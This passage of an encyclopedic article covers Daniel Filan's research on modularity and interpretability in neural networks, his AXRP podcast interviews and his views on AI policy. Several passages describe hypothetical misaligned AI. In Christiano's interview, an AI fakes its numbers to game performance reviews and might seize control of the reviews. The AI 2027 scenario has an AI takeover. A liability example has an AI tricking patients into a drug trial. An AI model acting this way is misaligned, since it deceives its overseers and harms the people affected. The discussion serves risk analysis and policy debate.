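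Another method needed less computation and changed only the starting weights. The researchers gave each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, then multiplied weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and weights between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, which kept the average weight size the same. Pruned MLPs trained on MNIST then had an n-cut of 5.75 instead of 8.88, with almost the same accuracy. Since the tags were random, this shows that a network can learn well with clusters in place, but not that the clusters mean anything. In CNNs, changing the starting weights had little effect, and the penalty failed.

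The 2021 paper was more careful about such claims than the 2020 paper, which had called each cluster a module. It mostly used the narrower word "clusterable" and left tests of what clusters do to a separate paper. It also used 12 groups instead of 4 and 50 shuffles instead of 320, and added the CNNs and the two methods for promoting clusters. The change in the number of groups probably matters little, since MLPs gave similar results with 4, 7 and 10 groups, though none was significantly clusterable with only 2. The 2020 paper's weakest results, which do not appear in the 2021 paper, came from ten MLPs trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images without dropout. Only one was more clusterable than all 320 of its shuffles, and five were less clusterable than every shuffle.

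### Whether clusters do separate jobs

Clusters of weights don't necessarily correspond to separate functions. A tightly connected group might perform several functions, or several groups might share one. The graph also ignores whether weights are positive or negative, so two strong connections may cancel each other out. The n-cut can also change when the network's behaviour does not. In a ReLU network, you can double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its outgoing weights without affecting the network's output, but this changes the strengths of the edges in the graph. Filan and colleagues rescaled the neurons to a standard size when they penalized eigenvalues, to make sure any clusters were meaningful.

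In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Hod, Filan and colleagues directly tested what groups of neurons do. Local specialization is the degree to which parts of a network each perform a recognisable sub-task. Judging this by hand would be slow, so they used two proxies that a computer can measure, importance and coherence. A group of neurons is important if the network becomes less accurate without it, and coherent if its neurons respond to related features of the input.

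Filan and his coauthors divided each network into 16 or 32 clusters, using either the weights or the correlations between neurons' activity. They then split the clusters by layer and compared each piece with 19 random sets of the same number of neurons from the same layer. Matching size and layer matters because removing any large set of neurons does damage, and because early and late layers do different work.

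More clusters were highly important than chance would predict, but the typical cluster was not always more important than a random set of neurons. In a VGG network trained on ImageNet, removing a typical weight-based cluster did roughly one and a half times as much damage as removing a random set. In the CIFAR-10 networks, it did only about half as much damage as removing a random set, even though an unusually large number of clusters ranked near the top in importance.

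To measure coherence, the researchers used an algorithm to create an image that activates a group of neurons as strongly as possible. If a single image can strongly activate all of them, they probably detect related things. On this measure, clusters in the ImageNet networks scored roughly 10–20% higher than random sets, and clusters based on correlated activity in the CIFAR-10 networks scored about twice as high. But removing a cluster typically affected the different classes more evenly than removing a random set did, so clusters did not specialize in particular kinds of object.

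The clusters have some functional relevance, but Hod and colleagues could not tell what any of them did. They recommended the method for finding groups to study further. Filan agreed in his thesis that the role of clusters was still unclear. He also noted that it is not obvious how to turn a transformer's attention layers into a graph, which limits the method's use on language models.

Another study in the thesis shows why Filan wanted new tools, because standard ones exposed networks' failures without making clear what the networks were computing. He and two collaborators trained networks to predict the reward in CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing otherwise. The networks did well on ordinary frames, but when the researchers searched for an image that one network would rate highly, they found a meaningless pattern with a predicted reward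 of 724. The networks also misjudged edited frames in which the player jumps up to the coin instead of coming down on it. Simple tests for whether a network tracked the distance to the coin gave only rough estimates.

### Predicting a network's structure from its data

Researchers can look for parts in a trained network by clustering it, or they can start with the data and use computational mechanics, a theory from the physics of information, to work out what an ideal predictor would have to keep track of. Filan interviewed the founders of Simplex, an organisation that applies the theory to AI safety, in the AXRP episode *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics* (2024).

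Suppose a hidden process produces a sequence of symbols. An ideal predictor keeps a belief state, a probability for each state the process might be in, and updates it with every symbol. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found that transformers trained only to predict the next symbol contain these belief states. If you plot a network's internal activity for many different sequences, the points form the same shape as the ideal predictor's belief states.

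An ideal predictor computes each belief from the previous one, but attention, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier symbols, processes those symbols all at once. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out how small transformers deal with this difference. Filan, a co-author, contributed project management and advice on the writing, while others developed the theory and ran the experiments.

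Their process has three hidden states, each paired with its own symbol. At every step it moves to each of the other two states with probability *x*, then produces the new state's symbol with probability *α*. According to their theory, attention starts with equal probabilities for the three states. For each symbol so far, it adds the correction that this symbol alone would justify, multiplied by 1 − 3*x* for every step since the symbol appeared. A later layer turns the sum into something close to the ideal belief.

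In one of their experiments *x* was 0.15 and *α* was 0.6, so the factor is 0.55. A single symbol raises the probability of its state from 0.33 to 0.60. If the same symbol comes up again, adding the corrections gives 0.75, and the ideal answer is 0.73. After ten in a row, adding gives 0.92 and the ideal answer is 0.82, so the later layer has more to correct.

The trained networks matched the theory closely. Their attention to earlier symbols faded at the predicted rate, almost regardless of what the symbols were. The theory also predicted that a network would need more than one attention head, the unit that decides how much weight each earlier symbol gets, if *x* is above 1/3. In that case, the process changes state so often that a symbol from one step ago makes its state less likely now, while one from two steps ago makes it more likely. The corrections therefore alternate between positive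 and negative, which a single head can't produce because its weights are never negative. Networks with one head did predict worse in this case. With two heads, one added corrections and the other subtracted them, as the theory required.

This is a real division of labour, and the researchers could predict what each part should do before examining the network. But such predictions require knowing the process that generated the data, which nobody knows for ordinary text. Piotrowski and colleagues studied one-layer transformers and a single family of artificial processes. Their account of attention fitted best when *α* was between 0.2 and 0.6, and they did not fully explain how the later layer makes its correction.

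### Recent work on single neurons

Much of the recent debate is about whether individual neurons make sense, which matters for modules because Filan built his graphs out of neurons. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron, so people must first untangle them with a tool such as a sparse autoencoder. Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. He estimated that in one open language model, roughly 90% of neurons have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Neurons that look like random mixtures have usually grown from one concept into neighbouring ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

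Work at Anthropic suggests the same. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Part 2* (2026), they used neurons to help find hidden behaviours in models. Neurons were also fairly good at detecting harmful text, though usually not as good as classifiers trained for the purpose.

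Cammarata's evidence is about single neurons and small circuits, so it does not show that networks divide into modules. But it helps with a doubt from Filan's thesis, where he was unsure whether neurons were the right nodes for a graph and suggested an autoencoder's features as an alternative. Neurons are a more reasonable choice if most of them have one main function.

Even if individual neurons were readable, researchers would still need to find larger parts. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, reported that only a small share of neurons matters at any moment. In the model they tested, keeping the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of each layer raised prediction error by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai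 (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on error to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. The share fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose about twentyfold, so anyone reading the largest model neuron by neuron would have to follow far more neurons for each word.

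## The AXRP podcast and Filan's views on AI policy

Filan was a PhD student when he launched AXRP in 2020. In each episode he interviews a researcher about their work, why they did it, and how it might reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI. The first three guests, Adam Gleave, Rohin Shah and Andrew Critch, were all CHAI researchers, according to CHAI's *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021).

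As of episode 50, Filan has published 59 interviews. Episode 7.5 exists only as a transcript because of problems with the audio. Nine short episodes, numbered 38.0 to 38.8, are from the Bay Area Alignment Workshop. Regular episodes are much longer; episode 50 runs for two hours and 39 minutes. Filan prepares by reading the guest's work and sometimes its critics, and he publishes a full transcript. In advice to would-be podcasters, he estimated that a transcript costs about $1 per minute of audio and said that it also takes time to listen again and correct mistakes. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving and listeners' donations fund the show.

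Most guests do technical research, but the range is wide. Katja Grace discussed her survey of AI experts in episode 10 (Filan, 2021). In episode 44 (Filan, 2025), the law professor Peter Salib argued that how advanced AI systems treat people will depend partly on how people treat them.

| Theme | Guests (episode) | Example of a subject |
|---|---|---|
| Reward learning and human feedback | Dylan Hadfield-Menell (8), Scott Emmons (33) | Problems with training AI on human ratings (33) |
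| Agent foundations | Scott Garrabrant (9), John Wentworth (15), Caspar Oesterheld (49) | How programs that can read each other's code might cooperate (49) |
| Interpretability and learning theory | Neel Nanda (19), Daniel Murfet (31) | Working out a network's algorithm from its weights (19) |
| Debate, evaluations and laboratory safety plans | Geoffrey Irving (16), Beth Barnes (34), Samuel Albanie (45) | Google DeepMind's approach to safety (45) |
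| Robustness | Adam Gleave (1), Daniel Ziegler (17) | Training AI to fail extremely rarely (17) |
| Language-model behaviour | Peter Hase (35), Owain Evans (42) | What language models believe (35) |
| Forecasting | Katja Grace (10), Jaime Sevilla (37), Eli Lifland (50) | When AI might outperform people (10) |
| Security, law and AI rights | Jeffrey Ladish (30), Peter Salib (44), Guive Assadi (48) | Property rights for AI systems (48) |

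### Paul Christiano on why people might build dangerous AI

Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, appeared on episode 12 of the show in 2021. He estimated that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. When Filan asked whether that figure assumed alignment had failed, Christiano said it averaged over success and failure, and that humanity would lose close to 100% of its potential in a complete failure.

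Filan asked how a misaligned AI system could be so much worse than a bad employee. Christiano thought the comparison was fair, but told him to imagine ten bad employees for every human being, doing nearly all the important thinking and running most armies. He said people could not easily take the work back, because nobody else could do it as efficiently and the systems might stop them.

Filan asked why people wouldn't fix the small problems before they met a big one, since these systems would spread gradually. Christiano described an AI system that cares only about its performance reviews. Suppose its developers review it every week, and one week it gets a good score by faking its numbers. When they find out, they retrain it to care about how its work will look a month later as well. This works because the system now has a reason not to cheat if it can foresee being caught. But it still doesn't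 care what the developers want. As they keep lengthening the review period, the only cheating that still works is the kind they can never discover or punish, such as seizing control of the reviews.

Filan asked why people would do something "so transparently silly" as applying a fix that predictably left a terrible outcome possible. Christiano replied that it would not look silly at the time, because every failure so far would have had a fix that worked, and the remaining danger would be of a kind nobody had seen. Worried people could only ask others to use less AI, which might be very expensive, and the others would say that a less careful competitor would take their place. Developers also might not be able to tell which fixes solved the underlying problem and which only hid it. Later in the interview, Christiano cited the response to COVID-19 as a reason not to assume that people will "just"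 do the obvious thing.

Christiano's answer explains how a series of reasonable decisions could end in disaster, but it is most convincing if there is little warning. He expected some warning. He thought some misaligned systems would fail in ordinary ways, for example by tampering with a review, instead of behaving well for years while waiting for a chance to take over. Much then depends on whether people treat small failures as evidence about large ones.

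Filan also questioned what it means for an AI system to be "trying" to do something, since a trained network has no obvious division into beliefs and desires. Christiano defined optimisation relative to what an observer knows. Suppose an observer doesn't know whether a computer will output 0 or 1, or which is more likely to lead to human extinction. The output is optimised for extinction if learning that it is 1 would make the observer think that 1 is the more dangerous answer. Filan pointed out, and Christiano accepted, that two people with different knowledge could disagree about this and both be right. Filan then raised the case of someone who is already certain of disaster, and so has nothing to learn from the output. Christiano replied that a designer could be sure of disaster without knowing which messages the system would send or which were dangerous. This definition covers many kinds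 of system, but it is not the structural definition Filan had asked for in 2020, because it depends on the observer as well as the network.

### Eli Lifland on AI 2027

Eli Lifland is a main author of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In the scenario, AI systems come close to automating all coding in early 2027 and are much better than the best humans at every cognitive task by the end of that year. It has two endings, and in the one the authors considered more likely, misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In episode 50, Filan told listeners that he was not speaking for METR, where he then worked and whose data the forecast used.

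METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The latest figure when they spoke was about 14 hours. Lifland's original model assigned a 45% probability to exponential growth, in which the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, and another 45% to faster growth, in which each doubling is quicker than the last. Under the faster growth, the time horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. Lifland expected something like this eventually, because an AI system that beats the best people at tasks of every length has no limit to its time horizon.

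Filan asked why that date should be in 2027 and not, say, 2053. A simplified example with an invented starting point shows why this is hard to answer. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each doubling takes 90% as long as the one before, which is the ratio in Lifland's original model, then infinitely many doublings take 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 months, or five years. If the ratio is 97%, they take 200 months, or nearly 17 years. But the first four doublings take about 21 months in one case and 23 in the other, so early data can hardly tell them apart. (Lifland's model measures doublings against computing power and efficiency instead of the calendar, but it has the same problem.)

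Lifland said this might be the method's biggest limitation. In the original model, he had chosen 90% because it seemed roughly reasonable. For a newer model, he relied partly on past data and partly on his sense that going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks takes more new skills than going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks. Filan asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the same data, get 2045, and be just as justified. Lifland answered that forecasts would have to rely on intuition until people agreed on which trend to extrapolate and what level of it would count as full automation.

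Given this concession, the forecast is still a reason to take 2027 seriously, but a weak reason to prefer it to dates some years later. Lifland had also found an error that made the original model exaggerate how much AI would speed up AI research before it could automate coding. His median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as AI that beats top human experts at practically every cognitive task, was now 2035. His co-author Daniel Kokotajlo had moved from 2028 to 2030, but still gave AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Lifland added that recent progress might bring these dates forward.

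Filan and Lifland also discussed how the misaligned AI in the scenario builds a successor that shares its goals, more or less at the first attempt. Filan suggested that if alignment is hard for people, it will probably be hard for AI too. Lifland agreed that the two were connected, but thought the AI would put at least 1,000 times as much effort into the problem as human researchers could. He also thought that passing on goals it already had might be easier than instilling new ones. But Filan pointed out that if an AI wants power for itself, a successor with an exact copy of that goal would want power for itself, not for the original AI. In the scenario, the AI avoids this by making its successor want to keep the world safe for the older system.

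### Making AI companies pay for near misses

Filan's favourite approach to regulating AI is to let people sue the companies that build it. He explained why in *Why I like AI doom liability*, a draft he posted hoping readers would either support the policy or find a flaw he had missed. It builds on the economist Robin Hanson's 2023 proposal *Foom Liability* and on a paper by Gabriel Weil, a law professor whom Filan interviewed in episode 28 (Filan, 2024).

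Tort law lets people sue those who harm them, which gives companies a reason to be careful. But it gives them too little reason to avoid a catastrophe, because nobody can sue after human extinction and no company could pay for a million deaths. So when a smaller disaster could have been much worse, Weil wants courts to award punitive damages, which go beyond the harm the victims suffered. The award would depend on how much risk of catastrophe the company took and how much preventing the smaller disaster would also have reduced that risk.

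Here is a simplified example with invented numbers. An AI system that runs a drug trial tricks patients into taking part, and they suffer $50 million of harm. The court finds that the company, when it deployed the system, should have expected a 1% chance of a failure like this and a one-in-a-million chance of an AI takeover that killed a million people. At $10 million per life, the takeover would cost $10 trillion, so the risk had an expected cost of $10 million. The company pays for that risk only if a smaller failure brings it to court. Because the chance of that is 1%, the punitive damages are 100 times the expected cost, or $1 billion. Before deployment, a 1% chance of paying $1 billion has an expected cost of $10 million, the same as the risk that the company would impose on everyone else.

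In his draft, Filan argued that a court can learn from an accident that has already happened, whereas regulators have to write rules now, when people know less about what makes AI safe. Companies, which know more about their systems than officials do, would have to work out the precautions themselves. The policy also imposes little burden if AI turns out to be harmless. It depends on smaller disasters coming before a large one, which Filan found plausible because he expected AI to advance gradually.

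Filan had pressed Weil on this assumption in their interview, suggesting that the most capable systems might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, which would leave no smaller disaster to sue over. Weil expected some failed takeover attempts, and some systems with goals so narrow that they would have no reason to avoid being caught. But he conceded that other policies would have to deal with any dangers that come without near misses.

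The damages would also be hard to calculate. Hanson proposed a fixed formula in which damages rise with the number of listed warning signs that were present. Weil thought this tracked the real risk too loosely, but the quantities in his own formula are difficult to estimate, and juries would have to choose between rival experts. Filan suggested looking for a simple formula that gives roughly the same answers as Weil's. He did not know how much accuracy would be worth giving up to make awards more predictable.

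Ben Millwood, who commented on Filan's draft, objected that a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 billion can take a gamble that will either triple its value or cause $100 billion of damage, with equal chances. Its owners end up with $3 billion or nothing, which averages $1.5 billion, so they gain by gambling. Making the damage ten times worse would not change their decision. Millwood thought the threat of prison might deter people better, though not perfectly.

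Filan replied that the law could require companies to carry hundreds of billions of dollars of insurance. An insurer would then have a reason to charge more for reckless plans or to demand that the company drop them. This answers the objection only up to the amount that insurers will cover. Weil said that policies usually cover at most about $10 billion, and Filan calculated that this would pay for about 1,000 deaths. In the drug trial example, if the one-in-a-million risk had been human extinction, the punitive damages would be $8 trillion. Insurance might therefore make companies much more careful without making them bear the full cost of the worst risks.

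Filan admitted that the scheme does not work for AI that governments build. In the United States, people can generally sue the government only if it consents, and a government is probably not trying to maximise profit, so damages may not change what it does. Liability could make matters worse by raising the cost of private development relative to government development. It would also probably make releasing the most advanced models openly uneconomic, although open models help researchers and many others, and Filan knew of no principled way to deal with that.

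Weil's proposal would also require a change in the law, because American courts generally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Weil thought courts were unlikely to drop this requirement. State legislatures could remove it, but when they reform tort law they almost always make it harder to sue. Weil hoped a future burst of political interest in AI would make his idea look moderate next to a ban.

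### Pauses and responsible scaling policies

Filan pointed out that a common complaint about pausing AI development also applies to responsible scaling policies. The complaint is that progress would be very fast after a pause, because computer chips and algorithms would keep improving during it and developers could apply all the improvements at once when it ended. Under a responsible scaling policy, a developer that observes a specified danger stops scaling its models until it has put a specified protection in place. Chips and algorithms can improve during that pause too, yet Filan had never heard anyone make the complaint about these policies.

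One commenter thought the complaint about pauses was mostly self-serving talk by AI companies. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, replied that several people with no ties to those companies, including himself, had made the same complaint. He had also criticised a responsible scaling policy for lacking a clear explanation of how it differed from a pause. He guessed that the companies see a difference because a pause under their own policies would be narrower, end sooner and disrupt business less.

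Other commenters also argued that these pauses would be shorter and so build up less of a backlog. Filan replied that he was not saying which policy was better. He wanted people to count the same drawback against both, and would have liked to see someone argue that responsible scaling policies are worth it despite the backlog. He also noted that the campaign group PauseAI wants a pause to last until safety can be guaranteed, so its pause would also end based on safety rather than on a fixed date.

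Filan is right that the complaint applies to both policies, but a three-month pause would create a much smaller backlog than a three-year one. In another post, he said he prefers modeling a decision to listing considerations for and against it, because a list can hide how much each consideration matters. A model of this decision would need estimates of how long each kind of pause would last and how quickly improvements would accumulate.

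### How to present an argument

Filan thinks that writers on LessWrong use invented dialogues too often. The character representing the opposing view usually doesn't make the best case for it, because the author hasn't tried hard enough to describe it in a way its supporters would accept. Ordinary prose can have the same fault, but Filan considers dialogues more misleading because the character seems to speak for real people. Dialogues also leave authors little room to admit that they may have misunderstood the other side. One commenter had felt the same way about some dialogues, but later learned that at least two were accurate accounts of real conversations.

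He has also warned readers that he is much more likely to answer criticisms of AI pessimism that he finds foolish than ones he finds clever, because the foolish ones are easier to answer. He recommends that people trying to make a vague question exact write three exact versions if they have time. He told a story, which he had not verified, about a prediction market on whether Obamacare would become law. It supposedly paid out on "no" because of how it had defined Obamacare.

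Filan hosts a second podcast, The Filan Cabinet, which he announced between episodes 18 and 19 of AXRP. On it, he interviews people about a wide range of subjects that interest him, without AXRP's focus on AI risk research.
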